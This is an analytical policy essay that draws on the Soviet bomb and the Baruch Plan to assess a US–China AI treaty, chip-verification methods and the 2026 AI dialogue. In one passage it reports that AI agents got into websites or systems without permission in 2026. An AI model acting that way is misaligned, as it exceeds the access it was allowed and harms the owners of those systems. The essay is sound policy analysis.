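American predictions of how long the Soviet Union would take to build its first bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave three estimates in three months of 1945, rising from about ten years to as many as twenty. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. The people with the most access to secret information generally gave the longest estimates.

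Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. But uranium turned out to be fairly common. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war because it had few uses. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the assumption that uranium was scarce also misled intelligence analysts. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, partly because they trusted controls on equipment exports.

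The analysts who expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 had evidence that it could come sooner. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts concluded that known Soviet ore reserves could not support such a programme, and kept their estimate. They repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The National Security Archive notes that they did so again three days before Truman announced the test.

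Today's estimates of Chinese chip production could be wrong in the same way, because they start from the memory chips that known suppliers can provide, just as the analysts started from known ore. If Chinese companies began buying far more packaging equipment or power than those estimates imply, that would be good reason to doubt the memory figures.

The American project gave the analysts a quite accurate timetable for the Soviet one. The Americans took 31 months from their first working reactor, in December 1942, to their first test, and the Soviets took 32 months from theirs, in December 1946. Steury faults the analysts for using this timetable, since the Soviet Union had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. But their error was to believe that the Soviet project was further behind than it was, and then to add years for the shortage of ore.

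This is one case, but it gives some support to forecasting Chinese lithography from ASML's history. It also suggests that the starting point is the weakest part of such a forecast, particularly when the project is secret. Gordin notes that people kept saying "five years" from 1945 to 1949, and few specified whether they meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile. Forecasts of Chinese EUV machines are similarly unclear about which milestone they mean.

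### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved them. Stalin was committed to his own bomb by August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

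The order of the stages was also a problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both first. A treaty that began with a full list of Chinese chip plants would require a similar concession from China. Negotiators could reduce the problem by having both sides disclose information of equal value at each step, but they would have to agree on what the information was worth.

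Inspection also posed a problem that probably could not be solved in 1946. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb project would also have learned where to attack. Chip inspectors would learn less of military use, but they could learn manufacturing secrets and the locations of plants that export controls have missed.

Confidence in a long nuclear monopoly weakened American support for a treaty. Many officials expected to stay ahead for years, so they did not fear an arms race. The monopoly was also much weaker than they thought. A war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. If American officials now conclude that China cannot match ASML before the late 2030s, they too may see little need to make concessions.

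### Whether the comparison holds for chips

In both cases one side controlled a scarce input, misjudged or might misjudge how long its control would last, and faced a rival determined to end its dependence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could easily see a treaty restricting its purchases of chipmaking machines the same way.

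Some differences make a chip treaty easier. To build its bomb, the Soviet Union needed nothing that the United States was willing to sell, while China wants foreign chips and memory now. A state without a supplier can mine uranium, but it would have to build its own EUV machine. The chip monopoly has also already lasted longer than the American monopoly on the bomb, since ASML has always been the only seller of commercial EUV machines.

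Other differences make an AI treaty harder to negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, that AI is worth far more to the economy than atomic energy was in 1946, and that no disaster has shown the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. They add that expanding a nuclear arsenal brings little benefit once a country can be sure of retaliating, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. They warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case.

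In later arms control, the Soviet Union seems to have become more willing to negotiate as its disadvantage shrank. NTI reports that the Soviet Union refused an American proposal to freeze strategic forces in 1964 because the United States was ahead. According to *SALT Treaties*, it hesitated over the December 1966 SALT proposal until May 1968, by which time its forces had grown considerably. China might likewise be more willing to sign an AI treaty once it no longer feared being locked into second place, even though the United States would by then have less to offer.

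For nuclear weapons, though, that readiness came after the arms race the Baruch Plan was supposed to prevent. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and SALT I only capped some of the missiles that carried them. An AI treaty meant to keep two rivals roughly equal could likewise start from a large stock of chips. But if the treaty were meant to stop anyone from training a particular kind of model, waiting for parity could mean signing it after the model existed.

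## How ready verification and US–China talks are today

Governments could reach an AI treaty sooner by preparing inspections and opening talks before they agree on a limit. Inspectors could start counting chips almost as soon as governments let them in, but most methods that would reduce the need for on-site visits still require years of development. The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about limiting it.

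### The main methods

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then show that nobody was using them for a banned training run. The table covers the main ways of doing this. It draws mostly on Scher and Thiergart and on Ansari, who rates 20 hardware-based methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Method | What it must prove | Readiness | Works with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
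| Chip registry and plant inspection | New chips went only to declared sites | Could start once governments grant access | Only if owners declare them |
| Data-centre inspection | Declared chips are still there | Could start immediately | Yes |
| Remote location checks | A chip is where its owner says | Need better protection against tampering | Some, possibly with an added processor |
| Power and billing records | Roughly how much computing a site does | Companies already collect them | Yes |
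| Bandwidth limits | A group of chips cannot join a large training run | Need minor changes to existing technology | Yes |
| Secure add-on processor | Chips do only the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting | Yes |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | 18 months to four years, then four years to spread | No, except in a weak form |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most, such as on-chip metering, are also the least mature. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are somewhat more hopeful. They describe six layers of verification that are largely independent, so if one failed, the others could still catch a violation. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.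 But they too note that most of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

### Counting chips

A registry would list every AI chip with its owner and location. Inspectors at the plants would add new chips, and owners would have to declare the chips they already had. This is mostly record-keeping, but governments have little practice at it. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none has set up an independent way to check them. The American reporting rule lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

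In data centres, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. They could check a random sample of the registered chips instead of every one. If they checked a fraction f of them and M chips were missing, the chance of detecting none of the missing chips would be about (1 − f)^M.

A high compute limit would need far fewer inspectors than a low one. Suppose the registry lists 20 million H100s. A violator would need 79 of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 79 missing, inspectors would have to check about 740,000 chips, or 3.7% of the total. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the violator would need 79,000 chips, and inspectors would have to check only about 760 for the same chance. In practice they would check more, because chips break and clerks make mistakes, so one missing chip would prove little.

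### Checking location from a distance

A chip can also report its own location. Servers at known places send it a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow this down. The method is better at identifying which country a chip is in than which building, and if the chip is in a city near a border, it may not identify the country either.

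Scher and Thiergart expect the feature to come with new chips or with a second processor placed beside existing ones. Software may be enough for some recent chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional location check of this kind, starting with its Blackwell chips. That could help a company track its own chips. A treaty would need more secure hardware, because a rival government would have to be able to trust the check even if the state under inspection owned the chip.

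### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is computing. One way to check is to have data centres account for their chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 H100-hours. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for about 99.2% of them to rule out such a run. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the centre could not break it within a year even if the operator accounted for none of them.

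Inspectors would then have to check that the accounts were true. They could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart say that would be difficult.

Power and billing records are easier to get, and they could reveal the training of a large model because it draws a lot of power for a long time. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. But weather simulations can look similar on a power meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often detecting training this way would raise false alarms.

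Software can also sort computing jobs by their use of power, network and memory. In one study it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If it were equally accurate on other work, it would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 harmless jobs. The operators in the study cooperated, so the result probably overstates how well the method would work under a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data. As a rough illustration, 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each is 400 kilobytes a second. To train a model of 100 billion parameters together with other groups, the chips would have to exchange updates of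 around 200 gigabytes. Each exchange would take nearly six days at that speed, and training normally needs a great many of them. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code, which should make the limit easier for companies to accept. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit as methods of training across separate sites improved.

The most ambitious proposals put the check next to the chip or inside it. In a design called FlexHEG, a secure processor beside the AI chip can compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting 20 million chips at a hypothetical rate of 10,000 a day would take another five and a half years, although governments could start with the largest data centres.

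On-chip metering would count operations inside the chip. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. A stronger proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. They would take up little space, at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors (0.5%), but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari argues that the chips would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could tell that someone had tried to tamper with them. The IAEA works to a similar standard, which may be much easier to meet than tamper-proofing.

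If none of this were ready, a government could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that the power was off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end ordinary AI use on those chips.

### How long it takes to replace the chips

Metering would need a new generation of chips. If work started in January 2027 and took 18 months to four years, the first chips with meters would appear between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. If they took another four years to spread, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

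Most computing power could have meters in less than four years. If the total kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, chips with meters would provide two-thirds of it after one year and almost 99% after four. But a treaty that capped chip production would slow this down, and inspectors would still have to find the millions of older chips and either visit them or fit them with extra processors. On-chip metering therefore looks more like something to add to a treaty later than a condition for starting one.

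### If China made its own chips

Visits, cameras, power readings and bandwidth limits work with any make of chip. So do interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. All of these would still work if China became self-sufficient in chips, provided it let inspectors in.

Plant inspections and a chip registry that starts at the plants would also still work, but only if inspectors had a complete list of Chinese plants.

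Verification features built into the chip depend more on concentration. Today Nvidia and a few other American designers could put them into most of the world's AI chips. If China relied on its own designs, Huawei and its competitors would have to add equivalent features, and each government would want its own engineers to examine the other's designs. Suspicion is already high. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. China might more readily accept a separate device that both sides had designed together.

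The methods that depend least on concentrated production are therefore mostly the ones ready now. They are also the most intrusive, so whether they can be used depends mainly on politics.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they added a dialogue on AI to their trade talks and held the first session in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the follow-up would also take place within the trade talks.

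Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. They also agreed to continue the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would share. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

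Even this modest channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. OpenAI's agents had already done this in 2026.

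On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two countries later wanted to check each other's tests, they could run the tests on chips that execute only code both have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this approach soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.

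The next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a result, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not discuss what superintelligence means. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement.

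The promise to keep humans in control of military AI is weaker than it sounds. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account says AI should stay under human control but names no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons also had no inspections.

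So far the US and China have discussed AI risks and, at most, whether to negotiate. The incident channel is meant for use after something goes wrong, and exchanging test methods leaves each country free to train whatever it likes. To negotiate limits, they would have to discuss what quantity to limit, such as training compute or chip output, and how to check it. Neither government has publicly proposed that. An AI treaty has not clearly reached the first of the stages that past treaties went through.

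Proposals for the next round are also modest. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. These requirements could be useful, but they would not limit training.

### What the two governments want

Trump has spoken both for and against AI regulation. At the summit in Shenzhen he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". A low training limit could well do that, given how much companies have invested in larger models.

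China sounds friendlier to international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. His government wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington directly, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. However, supporting the United Nations does not commit China to a limit on training, and Chinese officials have often presented access to AI as a matter of fairness to developing countries.

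Some of China's leading experts oppose slowing AI development, as they made clear in response to essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that called for more caution. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came first and that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked strategy institute, preferred to copy civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* adds that the experts favoured working with the United States on safety. These views don't settle what Xi would accept, but they suggest that Beijing would agree to incident reporting much more readily than to a cap.

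### The United Nations and the states that host chip plants

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that summarises research. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can set limits or send inspectors, and their mandate excludes military uses. China has proposed a separate world organisation for AI, based in Shanghai. In July 2025 it discussed the idea with representatives of more than 30 countries, including South Korea and Germany, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025).

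These bodies could help a treaty gain members after the US and China agree on the main terms, but they are less suited to writing those terms. Taiwan, which has the most important chip plants, is also not a member of the United Nations.

The Netherlands has gone further than most states in the chip supply chain in discussing AI rules with China. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. They also promised to keep talking about export controls. Berendsen insisted that those controls were for his own country to decide, so he would probably expect a say in any treaty that restricted ASML's sales.

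As far as is publicly known, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have not offered to let Chinese inspectors into their chip plants, and no government seems to have asked them to. Each depends on the United States for its security, so Washington could probably persuade them to agree. But they would want guarantees protecting their trade secrets, and Taiwan would want to be sure that inspection did not imply Chinese authority over it.

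### The case for a quick agreement

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Few past negotiators had such regular access to national leaders. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, the same officials could exchange access to chips for a limit on AI training.

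The presidents could make a first agreement as a political commitment, as the governments behind the Iran nuclear deal did, rather than as a treaty that needs the Senate's consent. They also would not have to wait for new hardware if they chose a high limit and let inspectors visit the largest data centres.

Incident channels have also come shortly before arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. They agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents in September 1971, eight months before SALT I. But they had already spent years negotiating both treaties, so the channels were probably more a sign of better relations than a cause of the treaties.

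### The case that inspection is out of reach

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. Bessent made the same point from the American side, saying the United States must stay ahead.

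Relations also worsened after Shenzhen. Washington warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing called the new limits on remote access to chips "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue might stop too.

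Military sites are a harder problem than any of these disputes. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres or inspect classified research. Exempting those sites would make a treaty easier to sign, but would be tolerable only if the limit were high, because a few hundred chips at one military site could exceed a low limit within months.

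An agreement in 2027 on incident reports or testing therefore seems quite possible, but one that lets each country inspect the other's data centres seems unlikely without a serious accident or a change of leaders. Barnett thinks a refusal to allow inspections could be reversed, and governments have changed their minds quickly before. Training inspectors, building a registry and developing secure processors would take longer, but each government could start on all three without the other's consent.
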